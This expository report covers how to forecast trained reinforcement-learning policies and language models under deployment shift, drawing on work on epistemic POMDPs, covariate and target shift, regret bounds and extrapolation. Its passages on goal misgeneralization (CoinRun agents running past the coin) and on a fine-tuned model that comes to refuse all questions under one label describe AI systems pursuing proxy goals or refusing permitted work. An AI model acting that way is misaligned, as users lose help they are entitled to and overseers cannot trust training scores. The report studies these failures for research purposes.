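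Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, describe what a policy should do when it can't identify its situation. After training, many different environments are still consistent with everything the training levels revealed. A test episode is like drawing one of these environments at random and not telling the policy which one it got. The expected score in a new level is then

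J(π | training data) = E_{m∼P(m | training data)} [ J_m(π) ]

where m is an environment and J_m(π) is the policy's score in it. The equation holds if the assumed prior over environments is right. Ghosh and colleagues call this an epistemic POMDP. A POMDP is a decision problem with facts that the policy can't observe, and here the hidden fact is which environment it is in.

The main example is a guessing game in which the policy takes an image as input and outputs a label for it. A right answer ends the episode, and a wrong one gives a reward of -1 and leads to another guess at the same image, up to 20 guesses. Suppose that for a new image, the best estimate from the training data is a probability of 0.6 for a cat and 0.4 for a dog.

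| Strategy | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Say "cat" every time | 0.4 × 20 = 8 |
| Choose at random each time, with 55% for "cat" | 0.98 |
| Say "cat", then "dog" if that fails | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 |

(The random strategy is the best one for a policy with no memory of its earlier guesses. Its probabilities are proportional to the square roots of 0.6 and 0.4.)

If the network has learned every training label, its first guess is always right, and training never scores a second one. All three strategies can then have zero cost on the training images, and so the same J_seen, although one has 20 times the cost of another on an uncertain new image. The second guess is like the rooms discussed earlier that a policy never enters, except that the network does reach it on new images.

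The experiment used a version of the game with photographs of clothing in ten categories. It compared a standard value-based learner, trained on 10,000 images, with two variants, one that guessed at random after a first mistake and one that worked through the labels from most to least likely. All three performed equally well in training. The standard learner did worst on new images because it repeated the same wrong guess until time ran out.

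Hedging can require an act that isn't best in any of the possible environments. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One act gives a reward of 1 in the first and −2 in the second, another gives −2 in the first and 1 in the second, and waiting gives 0 in both. Waiting is never best when the environment is known, but each of the other acts averages −0.5, so waiting is best for a policy that can't distinguish the two environments.

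The policy should randomize only where it is uncertain, so the amount of randomness has to reflect what the training levels left undetermined. On a path with ten left-or-right forks, where the goal is at either the far left or the far right, a policy that randomizes at every fork reaches the goal once in 1,024 tries on average. One that picks a direction at random at the first fork and then sticks to it gets there half the time.

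### Attempts to train the hedge

Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random subsets of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy. The combined policy takes the highest probability that any of the four gives each action, then rescales these so they sum to 1. If one policy goes left with probability 0.9 and another goes right with probability 0.9, the combined policy goes each way half the time. When all four strongly favor the same action, the combined policy does too.

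Procgen is a set of video games that generate their own levels. After training on 200 levels per game, LEEP scored higher than PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about the same in BigFish. With only 50 training levels in Maze, PPO's score on new levels fell during training until it was below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP's did not.

Zisselman and colleagues later improved on the hedge. They kept the group of policies but also trained a separate policy to visit as many different states as possible, and switched to it when the group disagreed. Exploring carried over to new levels much better than collecting rewards did. In Maze with 200 training levels, the explorer did 1.7 per cent worse on new levels than on the training levels, compared with 38.8 per cent for a policy trained on reward. The full method solved 83 per cent of new Maze levels, up from a previous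 best of 66 per cent, and 74 per cent of new Heist levels.

*Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that solve maths problems. Its method, BARL, treats several candidate answers as hypotheses and rewards the model for switching when the evidence counts against one. Averaged over four benchmarks, BARL beat GRPO by 0.4 to 1.9 percentage points on three small models. However, BARL also rewards progress within an answer, and it beat a baseline with that reward and no hypotheses by only 0.6 to 0.7 points, so the hedging itself seems to have added little on these tests.

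In another experiment, they trained two models with GRPO, one limited to 32 tokens per answer and the other to 1,024. The first learned to output only the final answer, without any working. It matched the second model's accuracy on the training questions but did poorly on the test benchmarks. A model can earn the same training score by memorizing answers or by working out solutions, so you can't tell from that score which it has learned to do.

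*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) builds on the theory of epistemic POMDPs for systems that learn from recorded data and can't gather more. It also distinguishes the theory from meta-learning, where the environment varies between episodes. An epistemic POMDP has only one true environment, and the uncertainty comes from having seen too little of it.

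### How to tell which rule a network follows

The first step is to count distinct scenarios rather than samples. Raventós and colleagues' standard run used 128 million sequences, but with 64 functions that was 2 million sequences per function, and the network memorized. For a game, this means counting levels rather than steps played. A thousand maths questions made from one template with different numbers may be closer to one scenario than to a thousand. A small count is a reason to suspect memorizing, but no single threshold applies generally. In the experiments it ranged from about 94 to over 16,000, and in the regression experiment it rose with both the number of variables and the size of the network.

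The next step is to compare scores on training scenarios with scores on held-out scenarios. The held-out set must contain whole scenarios absent from training. Fresh samples from training tasks are not enough, because M is the best possible predictor for them. The held-out scenarios should also come from the same population as the training ones, because scenarios from outside it would not test whether the rule fits that population.

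A gap between the two scores is hard to interpret without knowing what chance would give. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, ran a uniformly random policy on the same levels as the trained ones. In Heist, which pays 10 for a solved level and 0 otherwise, PPO's longer runs gave these averages:

| Heist levels | Trained policy | Random policy |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 6.94 | 3.54 |
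| Held out | 3.00 | 3.15 |

The policy had learned a lot about its 200 levels, but none of it measurably helped on new ones. These runs used only one algorithm and a small budget. Zisselman and colleagues reached 74 per cent with a better method, which shows that 200 Heist levels are enough to generalise from.

Keshari also found that how actions are picked can reverse the conclusion about whether a policy generalizes. In Miner, sampling actions from the network's probabilities scored 5.93 on held-out levels, about five times the random policy's 1.17. With the same weights, always taking the most probable action scored 0.60. The test should therefore pick actions the way the deployed system does, on both training and held-out levels.

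If both candidate rules are computable, compare the network's outputs with each of them on inputs where they disagree. After 60 heads and 40 tails, for instance, M predicts 80 per cent and G predicts 60. Wurgaft and colleagues use a relative distance,

½ × [ 1 + (d(network, G) − d(network, M)) / d(G, M) ]

where d measures how far apart two sets of predictions are. It is 0 for a network that matches G and 1 for one that matches M. A network that predicted 65 per cent would score 0.25, so it would be closer to G. But a network that predicted 10 per cent would score exactly 0, as if it followed G perfectly, so the two absolute distances belong in the results as well.

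It may be impossible to compute either rule for a large model. One can still put the network in a held-out scenario where its first attempt fails and record what it does next. Ghosh and colleagues' standard learner repeated its failed attempt, whereas the best rule for the population in the guessing game is to change approach.

These tests are best run on the final checkpoint of the network that will be deployed, since an earlier checkpoint may have generalized before the drift set in. Another copy may follow a different rule. Near the 94-chain threshold, Gibson and colleagues trained 64 networks that differed only in their random seeds, and some learned to generalize while others never did. Testing a smaller copy is riskier still. With 8,192 training functions, Raventós and colleagues' small network would move towards ridge regression with further training while their larger one would move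 away from it, so a test on the small network would give false reassurance about the large one.

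## Forecast behaviour when deployment changes how often situations occur

The mildest deployment shift changes only proportions. The policy meets the same situations as in training and each has the same right answer, but some become more common and others rarer. A network with frozen weights still does in each situation what it did before. Only its average score changes, to

J_new(π) = Σ_s w′(s) × score(π, s)

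where w′(s) is the weight of scenario s in deployment. Anyone who has measured the policy's score on each type of scenario can forecast the new average by reweighting those scores, even if the policy is nowhere near the best rule. The types have to be narrow enough that the mix inside each one stays the same. A chatbot's average on tax questions is a poor guide if users start asking harder ones.

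It takes more work to find out whether the policy that was best in training is still the best one available.

### Go and stop in new proportions

In the go/stop example, going pays 10 in case A and −20 in case B, stopping always pays 0, and B had a weight of 0.1 in training. Let b be B's share of cases in deployment. A policy that can tell the cases apart goes in A and stops in B, which averages 10(1−b). A policy that always goes averages

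10(1−b) − 20b = 10 − 30b

| Share of B | Go in A, stop in B | Always go | Always stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 7 | 0 |
| 20% | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| One third | 6.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 5 | −5 | 0 |

Going in A and stopping in B is the best rule for any mix of the two situations. Its average score still drops from 9 to 5 when B grows to half of all cases, so a falling score in deployment doesn't show that a better rule exists.

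If the policy has to treat the cases alike, going is best only while B makes up less than one third of them. If B makes up half, going loses 5 on average, while stopping loses nothing. The frozen network would still go, but retraining on the new mix would teach it to stop.

### When one rule is best for every mix

Covariate shift occurs when the frequencies of the inputs change but the probability of each output given the input does not. Storkey, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), gives the example of predicting lung cancer from smoking habits. A public smoking ban may change how many people smoke heavily, but it doesn't change the risk for a person with given habits, so a correct model of that risk needs no adjustment.

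The same holds for any well-specified policy class, whose best rule, as shown earlier, doesn't depend on how common each observation is. In *Lecture 3* of a short course on transfer learning, Feng and Tian (2024) prove this for models trained on log-likelihood. Their proof uses the KL divergence, which also measured the coin predictors' shortfall. This divergence is never negative, so a model that outputs the true probabilities has the lowest possible loss at every input, and therefore the lowest average loss however the inputs are weighted. Feng and Tian credit the first analysis of this to Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

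The counterpart in reinforcement learning is a 1959 theorem by Bellman and Dreyfus, cited in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues, 2019). Under this theorem, if the policy observes the full state and the policy class is unrestricted, a single policy is best from every starting state. Changing how often episodes start in each state therefore can't change which policy is best.

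A trained model only approximates the best rule, and a shift can make its errors more damaging. Maximum likelihood, the standard training method, chooses the parameters that make the training data most probable. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that with a well-specified class and enough data, this method is minimax optimal up to a constant factor. This means that no other method that learns from the same training data has a much lower worst-case error in deployment, even one that accounts for the new input frequencies.

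With n training examples, the extra loss in deployment is roughly proportional to

Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n

I_S is the Fisher information in training, which measures how precisely the training inputs determine each parameter. I_T measures how much errors in each parameter increase the loss in deployment, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In a linear regression with 10 independent inputs, each with mean 0 and variance 1 in training, the trace is 10 if nothing changes in deployment. If the mean input shifts by a distance of 10 and the variances stay the same, the trace is 10 + 10² = 110. The best rule stays the same, but the model's expected extra loss is about eleven times as large.

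Ge and colleagues argue that the result is increasingly relevant because large models are expressive enough to be approximately well-specified. But their main theorem also assumes that the training loss has a single minimum. Neural networks violate this assumption, since swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the outputs. They relax the assumption for one model with two equivalent minima, so it may not be essential, but the theorem doesn't yet cover deep networks.

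### When the mix changes the right answer

Even a well-specified class doesn't prevent errors if deployment changes how often a fact the policy can't observe is true. Suppose cases A and B produce the same observation, but the right act is to go in A and to stop in B. Suppose also that the best act given the observation is to go when B makes up 10 per cent of cases, as in training, but to stop when B makes up half, as in deployment. An unrestricted network trained on the old mix would still go after deployment, even though the right act in each case hasn't changed.

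A spam filter has this problem when the share of spam changes. Spam and ordinary emails may each look the same as before, but the probability that a particular email is spam depends partly on how common spam is. Storkey calls this prior probability shift, and *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) calls it target shift. Under both names, the output frequencies change while the distribution of inputs for each output stays fixed.

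If the new frequencies are known, Bayes' rule gives the correction:

new odds = old odds × (new base-rate odds / old base-rate odds)

Suppose half the training emails were spam and the filter gives a certain email an 80 per cent chance of being spam, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 10 per cent of emails in deployment are spam, the correct odds are 4 × 1/9, or a probability of 31 per cent. A filter that deletes anything it scores above 50 per cent would delete every email like this one, though 69 per cent of them would be legitimate. Storkey notes that when the new share of spam is unknown, the incoming emails provide evidence about it, since a large number of typical spam words makes a low share unlikely.

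Before relying on the result for well-specified classes, one therefore has to check whether the policy can observe the things whose frequencies change. A hospital's triage model might receive every symptom as input but not whether an epidemic is under way. The right decision for the same symptoms would then change once the epidemic starts.

### When the policy class forces a compromise

In the temperature version of the example, a network with a single threshold can't stop only on mild days. Training had 45 per cent cold days, 45 per cent hot days and 10 per cent mild days, so the network's best available rule was to go every day.

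Now suppose that winter changes the mix to 80 per cent cold, 10 per cent hot and 10 per cent mild days. Always going still averages 7, but going only on cold days averages 8, so the best compromise has changed even though mild days are no more common. If instead cold and hot days stay equally common while the share of mild days, b, increases, always going averages 10 − 30b and going only on cold days averages 5(1 − b), which is higher once b passes 20 per cent. The limit of one third applied to a policy whose only alternative was to stop everywhere. A network with two thresholds would have the same best rule for all these mixes.

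According to Shimodaira's paper, when the model is misspecified and data is plentiful, the best fit for deployment comes from weighting each training example by the ratio of its deployment frequency to its training frequency. With a moderate amount of data, the best weighting lies between those weights and equal weights. When the model is well specified, equal weights are best.

Storkey argues that the gain from such weighting is computational, not a fundamental modelling benefit. He illustrates this with a straight line fitted to curved data. A line fitted to all the training inputs is poor everywhere, while one fitted only near the deployment inputs does well there. A model that could follow the curve would fit both regions, so there would be no need to choose between them. By this argument, a large enough network avoids the compromise, which agrees with Ge and colleagues' view of modern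 models.

However, being approximately well-specified may not be enough if the shift is large. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, proved that a small misspecification can grow into a large error, even with unlimited training data. Suppose training has to choose between two predictors:

- Predictor 1 is off by 0.1 on every input, so its average squared error is 0.01 under any mix.
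- Predictor 2 is exactly right on 96 per cent of training inputs and off by 0.49 on the other 4 per cent, so its average squared error in training is 0.0096.

Training picks predictor 2. If deployment consists entirely of the inputs it gets wrong, its squared error is 0.24, 24 times that of predictor 1. In general, if some available predictor is within ε of the truth on every input, and no input is more than C times as common in deployment as in training, the predictor chosen by ordinary training can have a squared error of up to about Cε² in deployment. In the example C is 25, so the limit is 0.25.

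Amortila and colleagues built their worst case from a class of only two predictors. A large network could usually correct its errors on the 4 per cent without doing worse on the rest, so errors of this size should be uncommon. The result is still a reason to check where a model's remaining errors occur, because a low average training error doesn't show whether they are spread evenly over the inputs or concentrated on the few that deployment makes common.

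Agarwal and colleagues found a similar factor in reinforcement learning. For a restricted policy class, their guarantee multiplies the error from the restriction by a density ratio. This ratio is largest for states that the best policy visits often but where training episodes rarely start.

### How much regret a rare case can hide

A low average regret places only a loose limit on regret in a rare scenario. Regret is the shortfall from the best score attainable in the same scenario, so it can't be negative. Let w_s be the weight of scenario s in training and R_s the policy's regret there. If the average regret is at most ε, then

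w_s R_s ≤ Σ_t w_t R_t ≤ ε, and therefore R_s ≤ ε / w_s

With ε = 0.01 and a weight of 0.001, the regret in that scenario can be as high as 10, which is 1,000 times the average. The average alone would guarantee a regret of at most 1 there only if it fell to 0.001.

The policy that always goes reaches this limit. All its regret is in case B, where it loses 20 and could have lost nothing. B has weight w = 0.1, so the policy's average regret ε is 2, and ε/w is 2/0.1 = 20.

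The same reasoning limits the average after a shift. If no scenario becomes more than C times as common, then

Σ_s w′_s R_s = Σ_s (w′_s / w_s) w_s R_s ≤ Cε

When B grows from 10 to 50 per cent of cases, C is 5 and the average regret of always going rises from 2 to 10, again the most the formula allows. A scenario with a weight of 0.001 and a regret of 10 adds 0.01 to the average regret in training. If it comes to make up a tenth of deployment, it adds 1 by itself.

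These are upper limits, and the actual regret in a rare scenario may be zero. With unlimited training, a well-specified class would have zero regret in every scenario. But real training stops before rare scenarios have had much influence on the weights. GPT-4's failures on rare cipher shifts fit this pattern. Its average performance on ordinary web text would have been useless for predicting how well it would serve someone whose messages all use a shift of 12.

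Random testing can miss the problem. A scenario with a weight of 0.001 has a 37 per cent chance of never occurring in 1,000 test episodes drawn from the training distribution. If testers can produce the scenario on purpose, they can estimate the policy's score on it directly from 100 episodes, then multiply that score by the weight they expect in deployment. If they test each type of scenario separately, they do not need to guess the deployment mix in advance, because they can reweight the same scores for any mix.

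### A measure based on single acts

*Rationality Measurement and Theory for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Qian, Storkey and He, ICML 2026) develops a theory of how well a trained agent chooses in deployment. An act's "rational value loss" is the highest expected total reward available from the current state in the deployment environment, minus the expected total if the agent takes that act and then acts optimally. The agent's expected risk in deployment is the sum of its expected losses over the states it meets in an episode.

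The measure assigns each act a loss equal to the amount by which it lowers the best total still attainable, so the losses in an episode add up to the policy's expected shortfall from the best policy. This works because the agent observes the full state and can in principle respond to each state separately. But for the network with one threshold, the measure would assign a loss of 20 to every mild day, even when always going is the best rule the network can express.

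The paper compares the deployment risk with the same quantity averaged over training episodes, and calls the difference the rational risk gap. It splits the gap into an extrinsic part, caused by differences between the two environments, and an intrinsic part, caused by learning from a limited number of episodes while the policy keeps changing. The extrinsic part is at most

L_s H · W₁(p₀†, p₀) + H² L_s (L_p + 1) · W₁(p†, p)

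H is the number of steps in an episode. L_s limits how steeply values can change between neighbouring states, and L_p limits how fast a change in the environment spreads through the states the agent visits. W₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance that probability must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. The first term compares the starting states in deployment (p₀†) with those in training (p₀), and the second compares the probabilities of what happens after each action.

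If only the starting frequencies change, the second term is zero. In the go/stop example, put A and B a distance of 1 apart. Raising B's share from 10 to 50 per cent moves 0.4 of the probability over that distance, so W₁ is 0.4. The value of going differs by 30 between the cases, so the bound is 30 × 0.4 = 12, exactly the amount by which the average of always going falls, from 7 to −5. The limit on the gap itself is twice as large, 24, because the gap compares the agent's act with the best one and both values can change. The actual gap is 8, since regret rises from 2 to 10. (The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1, but rescaling the rewards changes both sides equally.)

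The second term covers changed dynamics, where the same action in the same state has different consequences. This goes beyond a change of proportions because the right action can change too. The term grows with the square of the episode length, so doubling the length quadruples it.

The limit on the intrinsic part depends on how flexible the agent's value functions are and on the number of training episodes. Regularization, which discourages complicated functions, should therefore reduce the gap. Randomizing the environment during training should also reduce it by making the agent less sensitive to differences between environments.

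The team tested these predictions on two small grid worlds with a deep Q-network, a neural-network version of Q-learning. In Taxi, the agent collects a passenger and drives to a destination. In Cliff Walking, it has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, which loses it 100 points. During training, but not in deployment, the environment replaced the agent's action with a random one at a fixed rate between 0 and 70 per cent. Taxi has 500 states and Cliff Walking has 48, few enough for the team to calculate the true value of every action.

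The gap grew with the rate of random actions in training, as predicted. At a rate of 10 per cent, randomizing the environment reduced the gap in both worlds, especially in Cliff Walking. So did a penalty on large weights, though its effect was irregular:

| Strength of the penalty | Gap in Taxi | Gap in Cliff Walking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.3 | 206.7 |
| 0.001 | 15.1 | 150.1 |
| 0.0001 | 17.2 | 204.5 |
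| 0.00001 | 27.0 | 167.8 |
| 0.000001 | 19.3 | 206.7 |
| 0.0000001 | 16.2 | 162.7 |

The strongest penalty did best in both worlds, but the weakest did almost as well in Taxi, which is odd if the penalty works by limiting complexity. Each figure averages only five runs, and the runs varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 22.9 for Taxi without a penalty.

An agent can also have a small gap and still perform badly. If it chooses equally badly in training and deployment, its gap is zero. In Cliff Walking, a penalty of 0.0001 raised the average reward from −96 to −42 while barely changing the gap. For a forecast, the deployment risk or the expected score is more useful than the gap.

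These experiments are mainly evidence about changed dynamics. With 10 per cent random actions, each step along the cliff edge has a 2.5 per cent chance of a fall, so an agent walking past ten squares of cliff loses about 25 points on average. A path one row further from the edge takes only two more steps, so it is the better route in training. In deployment the agent never slips, so the path along the edge is best. An agent that keeps to the safer row is following the best rule for its training environment, but the measure counts its detour as a loss. A test of changed proportions alone would keep the moves reliable in both environments and vary only how often episodes start from each square.

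## Forecast behaviour in situations training gave no weight

The less weight a scenario had in training, the more regret a policy can have there and still get a good average score. At zero weight the average puts no limit on regret, because nothing the policy does in that scenario changes its training score. In familiar situations, the best rule for the training distribution is at least a first forecast of what the network will do. It gives no forecast in situations with no training weight, so predicting behaviour there requires asking how training arrived at this policy and not another with the same score.

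### Ties outside the support

If deployment adds 20 new kinds of observation and the policy has two possible acts after each, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) ways to fill in the missing behaviour. They all have the same score on J, so training can't have selected one over another because of its score.

A new scenario makes a policy's behaviour harder to forecast only if it gives the policy a new observation. If a forger sends a chatbot exactly the same words as an honest customer, the chatbot has the same probability of giving each reply, even if every customer in training was honest. The reply is therefore easy to forecast, though it may do harm.

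A trained network still acts when it receives a new observation. Turner points out that an update generally changes behaviour outside its own batch, so this act is a side effect of updates that raised the score in other situations. The act depends on the architecture, the starting weights and the order of training.

A network with only two weights is enough to show this. It values an object at a × shape + b × colour, where each signal is 1 if the object has the goal's shape or colour and 0 if it doesn't. In training the goal always has both, and training stops once the network values the goal at 1. Any a and b that add up to 1 will do. Gradient ascent raises each weight in proportion to the strength of its signal, so where it stops depends on where it starts and on how strongly the architecture passes on each signal:

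| Network | Value from shape | Value from colour |
|---|---|---|
| Both weights start at 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a starts at 0.8 and b at 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Both start at 0, but the shape signal is twice as strong | 0.8 | 0.2 |

All three networks perform perfectly in training, but one assigns a value of 0.5 to an object with the right shape and the wrong colour, while another assigns it 0.9. The order of training also matters, because each stage sets the starting weights for the next.

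### Whether training prefers simple policies

People often guess that training breaks such ties in favour of the simplest policy, but researchers disagree about whether a preference for simple policies can be justified. There is a standard argument for preferring simplicity in predictions. Probabilities have to add up to 1, so a predictor can't give every hypothesis a high one, and it has to save the short descriptions for the hypotheses it considers most likely. Expected scores don't have to add up to a fixed total, so learning that one policy is better than it seemed doesn't make any other policy worse. A huge table of observations and acts also gets exactly the same expected score as a short formula for the same behaviour.

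Defenders of the preference for simple policies reply that it enters indirectly. If the world probably follows simple laws, the best policy under such a law can also be described briefly, by stating the law and an instruction to find the best policy for it. Training also estimates each policy's score from a limited sample, and a complicated policy's high estimate is more likely to be due to luck. Current practice doesn't settle the matter, since several leading reinforcement learning algorithms give policies a bonus for random choices, which is different from favouring simplicity, and penalties on large weights are more common in the parts of a system that make predictions.

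Even someone who accepts the preference needs to know which policy is simpler for that network. Wurgaft and colleagues could measure this for their transformers because they had written down both candidate rules and could compress them. Nobody has a comparable measure for "help the user" and "please the user", so simplicity alone rarely gives a usable forecast.

### When the network already contains the candidates

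Starting weights can decide a tie, and this can be easy to observe. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built two policies, named Alice and Bob, into a small language model, Gemma 3 1B. Every prompt was a multiple-choice question preceded by the label A or B. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse.

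The team fine-tuned the model on 1,500 transcripts, with 375 questions for each combination of label and policy. The model then began about half its answers with Alice's name and half with Bob's, and behaved as the named policy would. Next, the team trained it with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only. The reward depended on the answer, regardless of the name.

| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
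|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under label A | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy under label B | 0.40 | 0 |

The model now used Alice's name practically every time. Both labels came with the same questions, so it had not lost the knowledge it needed under label B. Reinforcement learning under label B had the mirror-image effect. (The team measured accuracy by always taking the most probable token. In preliminary runs with ordinary sampling, accuracy under label A doubled from 0.30 to 0.60, as one would expect when Alice's share of the answers doubles.)

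Alice scored higher than Bob on the training questions, but a policy that answers under both labels would have scored the same as Alice. Fine-tuning had given that policy almost no probability, so reinforcement learning had almost nothing to strengthen. J did not depend on behaviour under label B, so fine-tuning determined that behaviour.

Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse the process mathematically. In their idealized model, the component policies πᵢ never change, and training adjusts only their weights:

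π(y|x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y|x), where wᵢ = e^(ηᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(ηⱼ)

If rᵢ is the average reward of policy i in training, then J = Σᵢ wᵢ rᵢ, and gradient ascent changes each η at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − J)

They prove that, provided the rewards aren't all equal, the weight of every policy that earns less than the best falls towards zero. Among policies that tie for best, they prove that any early lead keeps growing. The lead grows because tied policies have the same rᵢ − J in the formula, so the one with the larger wᵢ gets the larger push.

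For example, suppose two policies always earn a reward of 1, a third always earns 0, and their starting weights are 30, 20 and 50 per cent. By the time the third has dropped to 1 per cent, the first has 82 per cent and the second has 17. The ratio of the first to the second has grown from 3:2 to nearly 5:1, even though both earn the same reward in training.

The paper acknowledges that its setting is artificial. Real situations don't carry labels, real policies aren't identified by name, and real training alters the policies as well as their weights. Three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, showed the same collapse to zero, but the team had trouble relaxing several of the simplifications at once. The experiment shows that better scores in training can accompany much worse behaviour elsewhere, but it doesn't measure how often that happens.

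This suggests forecasting behaviour by studying the network as it was before its last stage of training. A forecaster can sample many of its responses to the new situations and look for habits that correlate with high scores on the training scenarios. Here, starting the earlier model's answer with Alice's name under label B would have revealed the refusals before any reinforcement learning. With an ordinary model, the forecaster would not know such a marker in advance and would have to find one.

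### Goals that coincided in training

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a policy competently pursues, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In the best-known example, Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on CoinRun, a platform game that generates its own levels. The coin was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved it, the agents still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin. Reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in every training level.

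The example shows that an agent can keep its skill while pursuing the wrong goal, but not how to tell in advance which goal it will pursue. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to forecast this from the training history. They trained 298 agents in small mazes, each to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents then had a second stage of training with a different goal object. They tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, with 100 mazes for each of the 276 possible pairs. Some of the objects had a colour or shape that no goal had ever had.

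Training rewarded a single object in each maze, so it put no demands on choices between pairs. An agent could have preferred crosses to rings, rings to diamonds and diamonds to crosses. Brown and Young checked for this kind of disorder by giving each object a score for each agent and assuming that

P(agent reaches A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and predicted which object the agent would choose more often in each of the rest. The predictions were right for 89.73 per cent of the held-out pairs, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. This part of the analysis covered the 108 agents that had trained without distracting objects in the maze. So these agents had fairly consistent preferences in situations where training had not required any.

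The preferences reflected the training history. Shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from the first stage kept some of their value after the second stage, even when the second goal shared no features with them. When the two goals did share a feature, that feature became more valuable, and the new feature in the second goal gained less value than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young's forecasting method reproduces these patterns without running the network. It simulates the training of ten numbers, one for each colour and shape, in place of the network's 4.8 million parameters. An object's value is

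v = φ · Sw

where φ lists the object's features, w holds the ten numbers, and S is a matrix that sets how quickly training raises the value of each feature. (S also allows training on one feature to change the value of another.) Training on a goal moves w in the direction Sᵀφ until the goal's value reaches a fixed target, 1/τ:

w_new = w_old + [ (1/τ − φ · Sw_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖² ] × Sᵀφ

Take a target of 5, and let S have a 2 for every shape, a 1 for every colour and zeros elsewhere. The features then end up with these values:

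| Training history | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4 |

After the first stage in the middle row, a red ring is already worth 1 because it is red. The second stage adds only the remaining 4, by raising the value of both red and rings. At the end, a red cross is worth 5.8 and a red ring 5. If both are in a maze, this agent would choose the cross about 69 per cent of the time, although its most recent training was on the ring.

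The method used the same 57 fitted constants for all 298 agents. When the researchers fitted these constants only to agents with one stage of training, the method still predicted the preferences of agents with two stages better than the alternatives they tried. One alternative used only the last goal. Another used both goals but ignored their order, and it did nearly as well as the full method, so order usually mattered less than it does in the invented example.

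These results come from one type of network and one algorithm, with a single training run per agent. Convolutional networks, the type used here, are also known to favour shape, and a different architecture could have other biases. The procedure still carries over. The forecaster lists the goals that coincided in training, uses small agents to find out which features the architecture picks up first, and takes account of every stage of training rather than assuming by default that the agent will pursue whatever it was last trained to pursue.

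### Inputs far from anything in training

The maze agents met new combinations of mostly familiar features. An input can also be so unlike the training data that the network finds little in it to respond to. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found that predictions then often drift towards one constant answer:

f* = the f that minimizes (1/N) × [ loss(f, y₁) + … + loss(f, y_N) ]

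This is the best output for a network that can't use its input. For a classifier, it is the frequency of each label in the training data. In this report's terms, f* is the best rule for a very restricted policy class, so the training objective still has some bearing on behaviour for distant inputs.

The drift appeared in experiments with eight datasets of images and text, three loss functions, and both convolutional networks and transformers. A simple classifier, trained to tell each test set from the training set, measured how unusual the test set was. The more easily it could separate the two, the closer the network's predictions generally came to f*. This seems to happen because signals from unfamiliar inputs fit the weights in the later layers poorly and shrink as they pass through. The output then depends mainly on the network's built-in constants, which turned out to be close to f*.

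The training loss determines whether the default is cautious. In one task, the system received a reward of 1 for naming the right one of ten classes, −4 for naming a wrong one, and 0 for abstaining. One network had learned to predict the reward of each choice. As the images became stranger, its predictions drifted towards the average rewards in its training data. The average for any one class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the system abstained more and more. A standard classifier, which only learns which class is right, almost never abstained. The two earned similar rewards on familiar images, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the difference.

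The default can also be reckless. In the go/stop example, going averages 7 over the training cases and stopping earns 0. If a network predicts these payoffs, and its predictions drift towards the averages when it can't recognise the input, it would go in those cases.

Kang and colleagues report exceptions. Images altered to fool the network moved its predictions further from f*. Speckled noise on photographs of faces did the same in a network that estimated people's ages. That network predicted higher ages as the noise increased, perhaps because it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. In both cases the signals inside the network grew instead of shrinking, so it is worth measuring their size before relying on the default. The experiments also covered only single predictions. In a long episode, one default action can lead to a state where the network has learned strong but unsuitable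 responses.

The drift and the maze results are compatible if the two kinds of input differ in how much the network detects in them. A forecaster could therefore start with f* and switch to the list of coinciding goals if the new input still produces strong signals in the network.

### What an observer can rule out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how well watching a trained system closely can predict what it will do in situations training gave no weight. They assume that the agent picks the act with the highest expected utility according to an internal model of the world, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of every act in the training environment. Even under these generous assumptions, the forecast can fail.

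In their example, a medical system chooses between two treatments. It is then deployed to patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a certain level. Two internal models fit everything the system has done and observed in training, but they disagree about the new patients:

| | Success with treatment 1 | Success with treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Training patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
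| New patients, one model | 20% | 80% |
| New patients, the other model | 80% | 40% |

A system with the first model will choose treatment 2 for the new patients, and a system with the second will choose treatment 1. We can't tell from a system's past behaviour which model it has.

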